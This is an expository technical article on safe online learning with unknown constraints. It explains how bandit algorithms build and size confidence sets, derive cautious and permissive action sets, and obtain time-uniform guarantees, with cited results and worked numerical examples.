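# How confidence sets are built and sized in safe online learning with unknown constraints

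## The learning problem and what a confidence set does in it

In safe online learning, a branch of machine learning, a program makes a series of decisions, sees a noisy result after each one, and must respect a limit that it has to learn along the way. The usual mathematical model is the bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. It gets information only from the actions it takes, and no state carries over between rounds. In the safe version, every action has a cost as well as a reward. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give the example of a company that sends notifications to its app's users. The reward is the users' engagement, and the cost depends on the chance that a user tires of the messages and opts out.

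The learner knows neither the reward function nor the cost function. It can keep a confidence set of all the functions that fit the data reasonably well, and choose actions that stay within the cost limit whichever of them is true. The guarantee depends on the true function being in that set, so most of the theory concerns how large the set has to be.

### One round, repeated

In round $t$ the learner receives a set of available actions, which may change from round to round (each patient in a trial, say, has different options). It picks an action $a_t$ and observes two numbers,

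$$R_t = r(a_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad C_t = c(a_t) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $r(a)$ is the mean reward of action $a$ and $c(a)$ is its mean cost. The learner plays $T$ rounds. It knows the cost limit $\tau$, which an action's mean cost may not exceed. It also knows one safe action, with mean reward $r_0$ and mean cost $c_0 < \tau$. The difference $\tau - c_0$ is the safety gap.

Regret measures how much reward the learner gave up:

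$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( r(a_t^*) - r(a_t) \big),$$

where $a_t^*$ is the action with the highest mean reward among those available in round $t$ whose mean cost is at most $\tau$. An action that pays more but breaks the limit does not count against the learner. The formula uses means, so lucky or unlucky draws do not enter it.

Suppose $\tau = 0.5$, the safe action has cost 0.2 and reward 0.3, and the best permitted action has reward 0.7. The safety gap is 0.3. A learner that always plays the safe action loses 0.4 per round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. A useful algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than $T$, typically like $\sqrt{T}$, so its average loss per round goes to zero.

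The benchmark varies between papers. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), an early treatment, minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward and compares the learner with the best safe action. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) also uses losses, but its learner sees the full loss function after each round and gets noisy feedback only about the constraint. The paper compares this learner with a fixed action that is safe in every round. When circumstances change, that is a weaker benchmark than the best safe action of each round.

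A smaller safety gap $\tau-c_0$ makes the problem harder for any method. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, for every algorithm and large enough $T$, there is a linear problem with $d$ features per action on which regret is at least the larger of $d\sqrt{T}/(8e^2)$ and $(1-r_0)/\big(21(\tau-c_0)^2\big)$. With $r_0 = 0.5$, the second quantity is about 2.4 for a gap of 0.1 and about 238 for a gap of 0.01. They leave open whether the inverse-square dependence on the gap is the right one.

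### What "within the limit" can mean

The strictest constraint on mean cost applies to each action the learner actually takes:

$$c(a_t) \le \tau \ \text{ for all } t \le T, \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

Papers call this a round-wise or stage-wise constraint. The failure probability $\delta$ covers the whole run, so $\delta = 0.05$ means a 5% chance that something goes wrong in at least one round, however many rounds there are.

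A looser version lets the learner randomise. In each round it picks a policy $\pi_t$, a probability distribution over actions, whose average cost must satisfy $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_t}[c(a)] \le \tau$. Suppose again that $\tau = 0.5$, and that the learner tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with cost 0.2 and one with cost 0.7. Its average cost is 0.45, so it meets this constraint, although about half of its actions exceed the limit.

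In some problems, a limit on the average cost is the strictest constraint a learner can satisfy. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that when the actions are unrelated, playing the safe one reveals nothing about the cost of the others, so the first try of any new action may exceed the limit. The learner can still keep the average within the limit by randomising. If the safe action costs 0.2, a new one costs at most 1, and the limit is 0.5, the learner can try the new one with probability up to 0.375. In linear models, the learner can instead play an action part of the way between the safe action and the new one, provided such intermediate actions exist. For nonlinear functions on a general action set, they may not.

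Other papers limit a running total. In knapsack bandits, each action uses up part of a budget, and play stops when the budget is gone. In conservative bandits, the learner's accumulated reward must stay above a fixed fraction of what a baseline would have earned. If a cumulative limit averages 0.5 per round, the learner can use 0.4 in each of nine rounds and 1.0 in the tenth, because the total of 4.6 is below the limit of 5. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) criticizes such rules because they let the learner offset later violations with earlier rounds that were very safe but ineffective. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023) also distinguishes its per-round limits from cumulative ones, in which it includes budget and fairness constraints. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) requires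 the running total to stay within its limit after every round, which is stricter than checking only at the end and looser than limiting each action.

Sridharan and Yoo show that the problem is much easier if only the sum of violations has to stay small compared with $T$, because the learner can then play actions that might be safe.

All of these concern mean cost. *Safety by Design* (2026) instead constrains the realised cost, which includes noise, so even a learner that knows the cost function perfectly needs a margin. If the noise behaves like a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1, a mean cost about 0.245 below the limit is enough, by the standard tail bound, to keep the chance of an unsafe draw under 5% in a given round.

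The guarantees discussed below concern the mean cost in every round. Where the model allows it, chiefly in linear models, they hold for each action taken; otherwise they hold on average over a randomised policy. Guarantees for Markov decision processes, where actions also change a state, are mostly of the averaged kind. Guarantees on the running total of cost are included only for comparison.

### What the learner has to assume

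**The true function lies in the class.** The learner starts with a known class of functions $F$, called the hypothesis class, and assumes that it contains the true function $f^*$. Reward and cost can have separate classes, and $f^*$ stands for the true function of whichever is under discussion. If $f^*$ were not in $F$, no subset of $F$ could contain it, and guarantees that depend on a subset containing it would not apply.

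**The noise has a known scale.** The usual condition is that the noise $\xi_t$ has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale $R$, given everything that happened before:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(s\,\xi_t) \mid \text{past}\big] \le \exp(s^2R^2/2) \quad \text{for every real } s.$$

This means that the noise exceeds $u$ with probability at most $\exp(-u^2/2R^2)$, the same bound that holds for a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. If observed costs always lie between 0 and 1, then $R = 1/2$ is enough. The learner needs $R$ to judge how badly the true function could fit the data by chance alone. The condition refers to the past because the learner chooses its actions based on earlier results, so the observations are not an independent sample.

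**Values are bounded.** Mean rewards and costs lie in $[0,1]$, so one round can add at most 1 to regret, and two candidate functions can differ by at most 1 at any action. For their nonlinear results, Pacchiano and colleagues also require the observed rewards and costs to lie in $[0,1]$. In the linear case, they bound the lengths of the parameter and action vectors.

**A safe action is known.** The constraint applies from the first round, before the learner has any data, so the learner needs an action it already knows is safe. It doesn't need to know the exact values $r_0$ and $c_0$. Pacchiano and colleagues show that it can estimate them by first playing the safe action repeatedly, which adds regret of at most $32\log(2T/\delta)$ times the larger of $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)^2$ and $1/(1-r_0)$. This bound can be large, for example about 28,000 with $r_0 = 0.5$, $\tau-c_0 = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$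 and a million rounds.

The starting point can take other forms. Sridharan and Yoo assume a set of initial actions that are safe under every function the learner considers possible. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) uses a baseline policy instead. If the learner finds early on that no action is certain to be safe, it plays the baseline action with a little random exploration mixed in.

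### Centre, squared radius and width

A confidence set has a centre and a size. The usual centre is the least-squares fit $\hat f_t$, the function in $F$ with the smallest total squared error on the data so far. The set consists of every function that stays close to the centre at the actions already played:

$$F_t = \Big\{ f \in F : \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \big( f(a_s) - \hat f_t(a_s) \big)^2 \le \beta \Big\}.$$

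The number $\beta$ is the squared radius of the confidence set. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) aim to make it "just large enough" that the set contains the true function. *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (2026) uses the same construction for a learner with a distorted attitude to risk, on the grounds that its validity depends only on the noise. Sridharan and Yoo centre the set on a list of predictions, each made before the matching observation came in, rather than on a single fitted function.

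The width at an action $a$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values that functions in $F_t$ take at $a$. It varies from action to action, unlike the squared radius $\beta$, which is a single number for the whole set in a given round. At an action the learner has played $n$ times, the width is at most $2\sqrt{\beta/n}$, because every function in the set is within $\sqrt{\beta/n}$ of the centre there. $\beta$ alone does not bound the width at an action the learner has never played.

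In a small example, a learner can give a low or high dose, the cost limit is 0.5, and the class has three candidate cost functions.

| Candidate | Cost of low dose | Cost of high dose |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| $f_2$ | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| $f_3$ | 0.3 | 0.90 |

The low dose is safe under all three, so the learner starts there. Suppose that after 100 low doses the best fit is $f_1$. The squared distance from $f_1$ to $f_2$ on these data is 0, and to $f_3$ it is $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. With $\beta = 2$ all three candidates remain, and the width is 0.1 at the low dose and 0.6 at the high dose. With $\beta = 0.5$ only $f_1$ and $f_2$ remain, and the widths are 0 and 0.15. More low doses cannot reduce the 0.15, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ have the same value at the low dose.

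The function class determines how much data on one action narrow the width at another. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) analyzes linear functions, where playing an action reduces the width at every other action whose feature vector is not orthogonal to that of the played action. For general classes, it uses the eluder dimension, which measures how often a function in the class can still take an unexpected value at an action after the learner has seen related ones.

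Papers write these quantities in several ways, so some conversion is necessary:

- Sridharan and Yoo write the constraint as $f(a) \le 0$. Setting $f(a) = c(a) - \tau$ gives the form used here, and widths do not change, since $\tau$ cancels.
- Moradipari and colleagues put a lower limit on reward: at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's. Treating minus the reward as the cost turns this into an upper limit. One difference survives the conversion, which is that the best action always satisfies their constraint, whereas an ordinary cost limit can rule out the action with the highest reward.
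- In the linear results of both Moradipari and colleagues and Pacchiano and colleagues, the symbol $\beta_t$ is an unsquared radius. A value of 3 there is a squared radius of 9 here. Their distance also includes a small regularisation term on top of the squared differences on past data.
- *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* writes $\beta^2$ for what is $\beta$ here. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) limits the unsquared distance by $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, so its $\beta_t$ is already the squared radius.
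- For nonlinear functions, Pacchiano and colleagues define the set by an unsquared distance of at most $\gamma$, but the lemma behind it bounds the sum of squares by $\gamma$. The proof therefore supports $\beta = \gamma$. Read literally, the definition gives $\gamma^2$, a larger set than the argument needs, given that $\gamma$ is well above 1.

### Too small and too large

Suppose the learner takes an action only if its cost is within the limit under every function in the set. Then every action it takes is safe as long as the set contains the true cost function. In the dosing example, the learner may give the high dose once $f_3$ is no longer in the set, and the squared radius determines how soon that can happen. Each low dose adds 0.01 to the squared distance between $f_3$ and each of the other two functions.

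With $\beta = 0.01$, two low doses are enough. But suppose that $f_3$ is the truth and the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5. Two observations barely distinguish a mean of 0.3 from a mean of 0.2, so the fit picks the wrong one about 44% of the time. When it does, the learner gives a dose with cost 0.9 and regards it as safe. With $\beta = 2$, the learner has to wait for 201 low doses, and the chance of the same mistake falls to about 8%. With $\beta = 20$, it waits for 2,001, and the chance falls to roughly 4 in a million.

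The delay is unnecessary if the high dose was safe all along. If $f_1$ is true and the high dose earns 0.4 more reward per round, the delay adds about 80 to the regret with $\beta = 2$ and about 800 with $\beta = 20$.

Sometimes waiting does not help. Sridharan and Yoo describe a linear problem in which the only action known to be safe is the zero vector. Every candidate function gives it the same value, so playing it yields only noise, the confidence set never shrinks, and the learner can never safely play anything else. They also prove a general version. Suppose the learner knows the constraint function exactly on some set of safe actions, but every action outside that set is unsafe under some candidate that matches all the known values. If the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action by $c^*$ per round, then any algorithm that stays safe has regret of at least $c^*T$.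 A smaller $\beta$ does not help, because it cannot rule out candidates that fit the known values exactly.

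## From a set of functions to cautious and permissive sets of actions

A confidence set contains functions, but the learner has to choose an action. To get from one to the other, it finds the highest and lowest cost that functions in the set give to each action. Let $F_t$ be the confidence set for the cost function in round $t$, and let $A_t$ be the available actions. Two sets of actions follow:

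$$P_t = \Big\{a \in A_t : \max_{f \in F_t} f(a) \le \tau\Big\}, \qquad O_t = \Big\{a \in A_t : \min_{f \in F_t} f(a) \le \tau\Big\}.$$

The cautious set $P_t$ contains the actions whose cost is within the limit under every function in $F_t$, and the permissive set $O_t$ contains those whose cost is within the limit under at least one. Papers usually call these sets "pessimistic" and "optimistic", hence the letters. Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2024) explain in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* that the pessimistic set estimates the safe actions by assuming that whatever is still unknown about the constraint is as unfavourable as the observations reasonably allow, while the optimistic set assumes it is as favourable as they reasonably allow.

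### The safe actions lie between the two sets

Suppose the true cost function $c$ is in $F_t$, so that $\min_{f \in F_t} f(a) \le c(a) \le \max_{f \in F_t} f(a)$ for every action $a$. If $a$ is in $P_t$, the right-hand inequality gives $c(a) \le \tau$, and if $c(a) \le \tau$, the left-hand inequality puts $a$ in $O_t$. Therefore

$$P_t \;\subseteq\; \{a \in A_t : c(a) \le \tau\} \;\subseteq\; O_t.$$

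The proof doesn't depend on the noise, the function class or how the learner chose its earlier actions. The only uncertain assumption is that $c$ is in the confidence set. If this holds in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$, the inclusions also hold in every round with at least that probability.

Hutchinson and Alizadeh obtain the same inclusions deterministically. Their learner observes exact cost values at several neighbouring points in each round and knows upper and lower bounds on the cost function's curvature. The upper bound limits how high the cost can be at other points, which gives a cautious set, and the lower bound gives a permissive set.

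The width at an action affects whether the learner can classify it. If the width at $a$ is $w$, the highest cost in the set is at most $c(a)+w$ and the lowest is at least $c(a)-w$. An action with true cost at most $\tau - w$ is therefore in the cautious set, and one with true cost above $\tau + w$ is outside the permissive set. With $\tau = 0.5$ and a width of 0.1, an action with true cost 0.38 must be in the cautious set, but one with true cost 0.45 may not be.

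As functions leave the confidence set, the cautious set grows and the permissive set shrinks. A least-squares centre moves from round to round, so a function that has left can return. The learner can prevent this by keeping only the functions that have been in every confidence set so far. This doesn't weaken the guarantee if it covers all rounds at once. Sridharan and Yoo don't need this step because they measure distance from predictions that never change afterwards and use a constant squared radius, so a function that leaves stays out.

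The learner can also discard functions before it has any data. Sridharan and Yoo start by removing every function under which an initial safe action would break the limit. For nonlinear costs, Pacchiano and colleagues keep only functions whose value at the safe action equals its known cost $c_0$.

### An example with four actions

Suppose the cost limit is 0.5 and the class contains three cost functions, of which $f_1$ is the truth.

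| Function | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (true) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| $f_2$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| $f_3$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The truly safe actions are $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$. With all three functions in the confidence set, the highest possible costs of the four actions are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, so only $a_0$ is cautious. Their lowest possible costs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so all four are permissive.

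The learner plays $a_0$. The function $f_3$ gives this action a cost of 0.2 and the other two give it 0.1, so enough plays will rule out $f_3$. The highest cost of $a_1$ then falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and $a_1$ joins the cautious set.

Playing $a_0$ more times cannot distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$, because they agree there. They differ by 0.1 at $a_1$, so the learner can now rule out $f_2$ by playing $a_1$.

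| Functions left | Cautious set | Permissive set |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1, f_2, f_3$ | $a_0$ | $a_0, a_1, a_2, a_3$ |
| $f_1, f_2$ | $a_0, a_1$ | $a_0, a_1, a_2, a_3$ |
| $f_1$ | $a_0, a_1, a_2$ | $a_0, a_1, a_2$ |

At the end, the learner knows that $a_2$ is safe and $a_3$ is not, although it has played neither. It had to rule out $f_3$ before $f_2$, because the action that rules out $f_2$ becomes available only after $f_3$ is ruled out. If the learner had known in advance that the constraint value of $a_0$ is exactly 0.1, it would have ruled out $f_3$ before the first round.

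If $f_3$ instead gives $a_0$ a cost of 0.1 rather than 0.2, all three functions agree at $a_0$, which is still the only cautious action. However often the learner plays it, the squared distance between any two functions stays at zero, so the confidence set keeps all three. The worst-case cost of $a_1$ therefore stays at 0.6, and the cautious set never grows. Even knowing the exact cost of $a_0$ no longer helps.

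### When the cautious set cannot grow

The altered example is a small case of Sridharan and Yoo's impossibility result, since no amount of data can expand the safe set $\{a_0\}$. Actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ stay outside it because of $f_3$, and $a_3$ stays outside because of $f_1$. Suppose the rewards of $a_0$ to $a_3$ are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, and the learner knows them. Any algorithm that stays safe then gets 0.4 less reward per round than it would from $a_2$.

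Sridharan and Yoo also give a general test for when this happens. In each round, compare the reward of a good choice from the permissive set with the reward of the cautious action that the learner actually plays. Then subtract a constant $\kappa$ times the width at the played action:

$$V_t(\kappa) = \text{reward given up by playing cautiously} \;-\; \kappa \times \text{width at the action played}.$$

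The constant $\kappa$ sets how much reward the learner may give up per unit of width. Giving up reward is acceptable if the played action has a large width, since observing its cost can then shrink the confidence set. By the theorem, if the average of $V_t(\kappa)$ stays above zero in the long run for some $\kappa > 0$ under every rule for picking cautious actions, then no algorithm that is safe in every round with high probability can have regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

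The proof assumes a finite eluder dimension, which forces the average width at the played actions towards zero. If the learner still gives up reward as the width shrinks, it must be confined to actions whose costs it can estimate to any precision, none of which reveals another safe action. Sridharan and Yoo then suppose the learner knows from the start that all of these actions are safe. The extra information can only help, but the learner still cannot move beyond them.

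In the altered example, the learner gives up 0.4 per round and the width at $a_0$ is zero, so $V_t(\kappa)$ is 0.4 in every round for every $\kappa$. With the original costs, the learner gives up 0.4 per round at first and 0.2 later, but only for a limited number of rounds, so the long-run average can fall to zero.

The theorem covers a simplified problem in which rewards don't change between rounds and every unsafe action has exactly the same reward as the best safe one. It also concerns only the limit of many rounds, so it doesn't show how long a learner would have to wait for a cautious set that grows slowly.

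For a finite list of actions, Sridharan and Yoo give a condition that rules out the trap. Any two functions in the class must differ by at least some $\Delta_0 > 0$ at one of the initially safe actions. The learner can then identify the true function without leaving those actions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The original example violates it because $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree at $a_0$, but the learner still succeeds by using $a_1$.

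Pacchiano and colleagues warn about another instance, in which the actions are unrelated. The set containing only the safe action cannot grow, because for any other action, some function in the class matches the safe action's known cost $c_0$ and gives the other action a cost of 1.

**Linear costs.** Pacchiano and colleagues avoid the trap by assuming that the action set is star-convex around the safe action, meaning it contains the whole line segment from the safe action to any other action in the set. Suppose the three functions in the altered example are linear and the learner can play the midpoint between $a_0$ and $a_2$. The midpoint costs 0.25 under $f_1$, 0.40 under $f_2$ and 0.45 under $f_3$. It is cautious because all three costs are below 0.5, and playing it lets the learner tell the functions apart because the costs differ.

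**Nonlinear costs.** The midpoint argument fails for a general nonlinear class, because the costs at the two ends of a segment don't determine the cost in between. Two actions that cost 0.1 could have an action that costs 0.9 halfway between them. A limit on each action would need strong assumptions about the action set, so Pacchiano and colleagues limit only the average cost of a randomised policy here. Such an average is always linear in the probabilities, even if the cost function isn't linear in the actions. The cautious set becomes a set of policies:

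$$\Big\{\pi : \max_{f \in F_t} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(a)] \le \tau\Big\}.$$

In the altered example, the highest-reward policy in this set plays $a_0$ with probability 0.20, $a_2$ with probability 0.48 and $a_3$ with probability 0.32. Its average cost is 0.5 under $f_1$, 0.484 under $f_2$ and 0.5 under $f_3$, and its average reward is 0.62. The learner is no longer stuck, but in almost a third of rounds it plays $a_3$, whose true cost is 0.9.

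For unrelated actions, Pacchiano and colleagues use a separate upper bound on the cost of each action, and there is always a best policy that mixes at most two actions. If the bounds are the worst-case costs from the altered example, this policy plays $a_2$ with probability 4/7 and $a_0$ otherwise, for an average reward of about 0.53. The reward is lower because the method does not account for the fact that $a_2$ and $a_3$ cannot both have their worst-case cost under the same function.

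### Three designs and what they guarantee

**Optimistic reward over the cautious set.** The learner computes the cautious set and plays the action in it with the highest optimistic reward. The set is never empty, because it contains the safe action in every round. As long as the true cost function is in the confidence set, no action the learner plays breaks the limit.

If the costs are the original ones, the rewards are those above, the squared radius is 2, and the best fit is $f_1$ throughout, the learner plays $a_0$ for 201 rounds and $a_1$ for another 201 before it can play $a_2$. It never exceeds the limit, and it loses about 121 in reward.

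Optimism about reward doesn't always lead the learner to the informative action. If $a_0$ had reward 0.5 and $a_1$ had reward 0.4, the learner would keep playing $a_0$ even after $a_1$ had entered the cautious set, and it would never rule out $f_2$. Pacchiano and colleagues address this by inflating the optimistic reward of actions whose cost is uncertain. They prove regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, for linear problems with star-convex action sets.

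Finding the best cautious action can be computationally hard, even when the action set is convex. Pacchiano and colleagues give an efficient version for action sets made of finitely many segments that start at the safe action. The optimistic reward is convex along each segment, so the learner only has to check the two ends of the segment's cautious part to find the maximum there.

Other algorithms first choose a target from the permissive set and then play a cautious action near it. For linear constraints, Sridharan and Yoo shrink the target towards the zero vector until it is in the cautious set. The reward lost is at most a constant times the width at the action played, so the learner gives up reward only where it can still learn. Hutchinson and Alizadeh move from the current action towards the target and stop at the edge of the cautious set. They show that if the observed points are spaced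 closely enough, the learner can always go at least a fraction $M/L$ of the way, where $M$ and $L$ are the lower and upper bounds on curvature.

A learner that can tolerate some violations may be optimistic about both reward and cost, choosing directly from the permissive set. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) studies this approach, which needs no safe action to start from. The permissive set contains the best safe action whenever the true cost function is in the confidence set.

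The same condition limits the size of each violation. A permissive action has a lowest possible cost of at most $\tau$, and its true cost exceeds that lowest value by at most the width. So

$$c(a_t) \le \min_{f\in F_t} f(a_t) + \text{width at } a_t \le \tau + \text{width at } a_t.$$

Total violations are therefore at most the sum of the widths at the actions played, which in linear problems grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, but the violation in any single round can be large. In the four-action example, $a_2$ and $a_3$ tie for the highest reward. If the learner picks $a_3$, nine rounds are enough to rule out $f_2$ and $f_3$ with the same squared radius of 2, because the functions differ so much at $a_3$. It loses no reward, but the constraint value is 0.9 in each of the nine rounds, and the excess over the limit adds up to 3.6. If it picks $a_2$, it commits no violations. Both choices also work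 in the altered example, where the cautious learner is stuck.

Chen and colleagues count reward shortfalls and violations separately and do not let good rounds offset bad ones. For linear problems with $d$ features per action, they prove that the total reward shortfall over $T$ rounds grows at most on the order of $d^2\log^2 T$, divided by a constant that measures how clearly the problem separates good actions from bad ones. Total violations are of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. These bounds require a mild condition on the constraints that meet at the best action.

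If the learner ignores violations smaller than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the remaining violations also grow only like $d^2\log^2 T$, divided by the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and the same constant. The $\sqrt{T}$ bound follows because the ignored violations add at most $\varepsilon T$, and choosing $\varepsilon$ close to $d\log T/\sqrt{T}$ makes the bounds on the ignored and remaining violations about equal.

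No algorithm can keep both totals well below $\sqrt{T}$ on every linear problem. Chen and colleagues show this with a learner that must find the largest $x$ between 0 and 1 subject to $ax \le 0.25$, where $a$ is either 0.495 or 0.505. The best choice is about 0.505 in the first case and 0.495 in the second. With noise of standard deviation around 1, the learner cannot reliably tell which case it is in within 10,000 rounds. If it always plays 0.5, it loses about 50 in reward in the first case and accumulates about 25 in violations in the second. The difficulty comes from having to locate the best point precisely, so it disappears with a finite list of actions, where both totals grow only like $\log^2 T$.

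Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation with two-dimensional actions, one unknown limit and 10,000 rounds. Their learner had almost no regret and total violations of about 800, an average of 0.08 per round on a limit of 0.5. Safe-LTS, a cautious method that chooses actions by randomly sampling plausible reward functions, had no violations, but its regret was more than 7,000, compared with a best possible total reward of 20,000. The simulation covers only one problem, and Safe-LTS is not the strongest cautious method. In simulations by Pacchiano and colleagues, their own method had lower regret than Safe-LTS and still stayed within the limit.

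The case for accepting violations depends on the application. Chen and colleagues argue that a patient whose organ-function score drops slightly more than the protocol allows will usually be no worse off, and that engineers build in safety margins. That is a reasonable defence of many small violations, but not of nine doses at nearly twice the limit.

**A tightened cost limit.** *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, whose limit applies to the running total of cost, doesn't use a cautious set. Its learner aims for a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it over time. With $K$ constraints, the limit in round $t$ is stricter by

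$$\varepsilon_t = K^{0.75}\sqrt{6/t}.$$

For one constraint, this is about 0.24 in round 100 and 0.024 in round 10,000. The learner keeps a running count that rises when the cost exceeds the tightened limit and falls, though never below zero, when the cost is under it. It then plays the action that maximizes optimistic reward minus a penalty equal to the action's cost times the count times a factor that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. In the main version, the learner sees the costs of all actions before it chooses, so it doesn't need to estimate a cost function.

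The method needs no particular safe action. It assumes instead that some policy keeps every average cost at least a known amount $s$ below its limit. Early violations are possible, but the tightening builds up a reserve that eventually cancels them. For one constraint, the expected running total is within its limit once

$$\sqrt{t} \;\ge\; \frac{48}{s}\log\frac{16}{s} + \frac{24}{s^2} + \frac{30}{s} + 8.$$

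With $s = 0.3$ this takes about 1.02 million rounds, and with $s = 0.1$ about 26 million. These numbers don't depend on the horizon $T$. When the costs are linear and the learner sees them only after acting, the waiting time also grows like $\log^2 T$.

In practice the wait can be much shorter. In a simulation of assigning hospital patients to wards, with less tightening than the theory prescribes, violations of the three types of constraint ended after 32, 50 and 54 rounds. Even then, individual actions may exceed the limit.

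### Several constraints at once

With $m$ cost functions, each with its own limit $\tau_i$, the learner keeps one confidence set per cost function and computes a cautious set from each. It may play only the actions in the intersection,

$$P_t = P_{t,1} \cap P_{t,2} \cap \dots \cap P_{t,m}.$$

If the cautious sets are $\{a_0,a_1,a_2\}$ for one cost and $\{a_0,a_2,a_3\}$ for another, the learner can choose $a_0$ or $a_2$, which are in both sets. Every action in the intersection stays within all the limits, as long as each confidence set contains its true function. The permissive set is also the intersection of the permissive sets for each cost. Sridharan and Yoo use both intersections and define the width at an action as its largest width across the constraints.

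A second constraint can stop the learner from learning about the first. In the original four-action example, suppose that $a_1$ breaks a second limit and that $a_0$ and $a_2$ respect it. The learner can still rule out $f_3$ by playing $a_0$. But it can no longer play $a_1$, which it needs to distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$, so $a_2$ never enters the cautious set even though it respects both limits.

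In the linear setting, where intermediate actions prevent this, extra constraints add fairly little to the regret bound. Pacchiano and colleagues' bound keeps the same form but uses the smallest safety gap, so if the gaps are 0.3 and 0.05, it uses 0.05. Sridharan and Yoo's bound grows in proportion to $m$, because it sums the eluder dimensions of the separate constraints. The learner must also divide its failure probability among the confidence sets, which enlarges each squared radius by a term that grows like $\log m$.

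These results assume that the learner observes every cost separately. Sridharan and Yoo also consider a learner that sees only the name of one constraint each round, where the most badly violated constraint is the most likely to be named. They state that this learner can still learn safely if it fits all the cost functions together by logistic regression.

The other two designs scale worse with the number of constraints. The version of Chen and colleagues' method that can be run in practice solves $(2d)^{m+1}$ optimisation problems per round. With ten features, that is 400 problems for one unknown constraint and 64 million for five. With a tightened limit and $s = 0.3$, going from one constraint to five raises the proven waiting time from about a million rounds to hundreds of millions.

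## Guarantees that hold in every round at once

A learner that plays only cautious actions stays within its cost limit as long as the confidence set contains the true cost function in every round. This requires a single probability guarantee that covers the whole run. An ordinary confidence interval is not enough, because its guarantee holds only for one sample size fixed in advance.

### The order of the quantifiers

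Two statements about the true function $f^*$ and the confidence sets $F_1, F_2, \dots$ look much alike:

$$\text{per round:}\quad \mathbb{P}\big(f^* \in F_t\big) \ge 1-\delta \ \text{ for every } t,$$

$$\text{uniform in time:}\quad \mathbb{P}\big(f^* \in F_t \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes, the key difference is that "for every $t$" is inside the probability in the uniform version.

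Suppose a run has 20 rounds, and the confidence set misses the true function in exactly one of them, chosen at random. In any given round, the set contains the true function with probability 95%, so the per-round statement holds with $\delta = 0.05$. But every run contains a miss, so the probability in the uniform statement, that the set contains the true function in every round, is zero.

Real confidence sets share most of their data from one round to the next, so their misses tend to occur together, but single-round intervals still fail eventually. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a sum of $t$ independent noise terms is certain to eventually exceed any fixed multiple of $\sqrt t$, and a single-round interval allows for only a fixed multiple. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) ran 10,000 simulations of up to 100,000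 coin flips each. The chance that a single-round 95% interval had missed at least once rose above 5% as the data came in, but it stayed below 5% for their uniform intervals.

A few misses have little effect on regret. Each miss lowers the reward by at most 1, so with $\delta = 1/T$ the expected loss from misses is at most 1 over the whole run. But a single miss can break the safety guarantee, and with $\delta = 0.05$ the per-round statement allows an average of 500 misses over 10,000 rounds.

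Another problem is that the learner chooses its actions using past data. It may try an action until the average cost looks low and then move on. A uniform bound covers this case, but a bound for the average of exactly 50 plays does not, because the number of plays depends on the results. Howard and colleagues prove that a guarantee for all sample sizes at once is equivalent to a guarantee at every random time, whatever rule picks that time.

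### Loose wording in theorems

Papers often word per-round guarantees and guarantees for all rounds at once almost identically. Pacchiano and colleagues quote a bound for linear models that gives the formula for the radius, then "for all $t$", then the claim that the inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. A reader could take this as a per-round claim, but in their proof they define a single event, in which the inequality holds for all $t$ up to $T$, and assign probability $1-\delta$ to that event.

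One of their later lemmas has the form "for all $t$, with probability at least $1-\delta$", which literally gives a guarantee for each round separately. The stronger guarantee, for all rounds at once, also holds because the proof uses the same event. An appendix lemma claims a bound for all $t$ simultaneously, but its proof states a probability bound for each $t$ separately near the end. The simultaneous bound still holds, because the proof begins with a uniform bound from Howard and colleagues and the steps up to that line are algebra on the same event.

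So it is worth checking how the proof defines its event, and whether "for all $t$" is part of that definition.

### A union bound over rounds

The simplest way to get a uniform guarantee is to use the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. If each of $T$ rounds has failure probability $\delta/T$, the probability that at least one round fails is at most $\delta$.

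Take the average $\bar X_t$ of $t$ observations with mean $\mu$ and 1-sub-Gaussian noise. For one fixed $t$,

$$|\bar X_t - \mu| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{t}} \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

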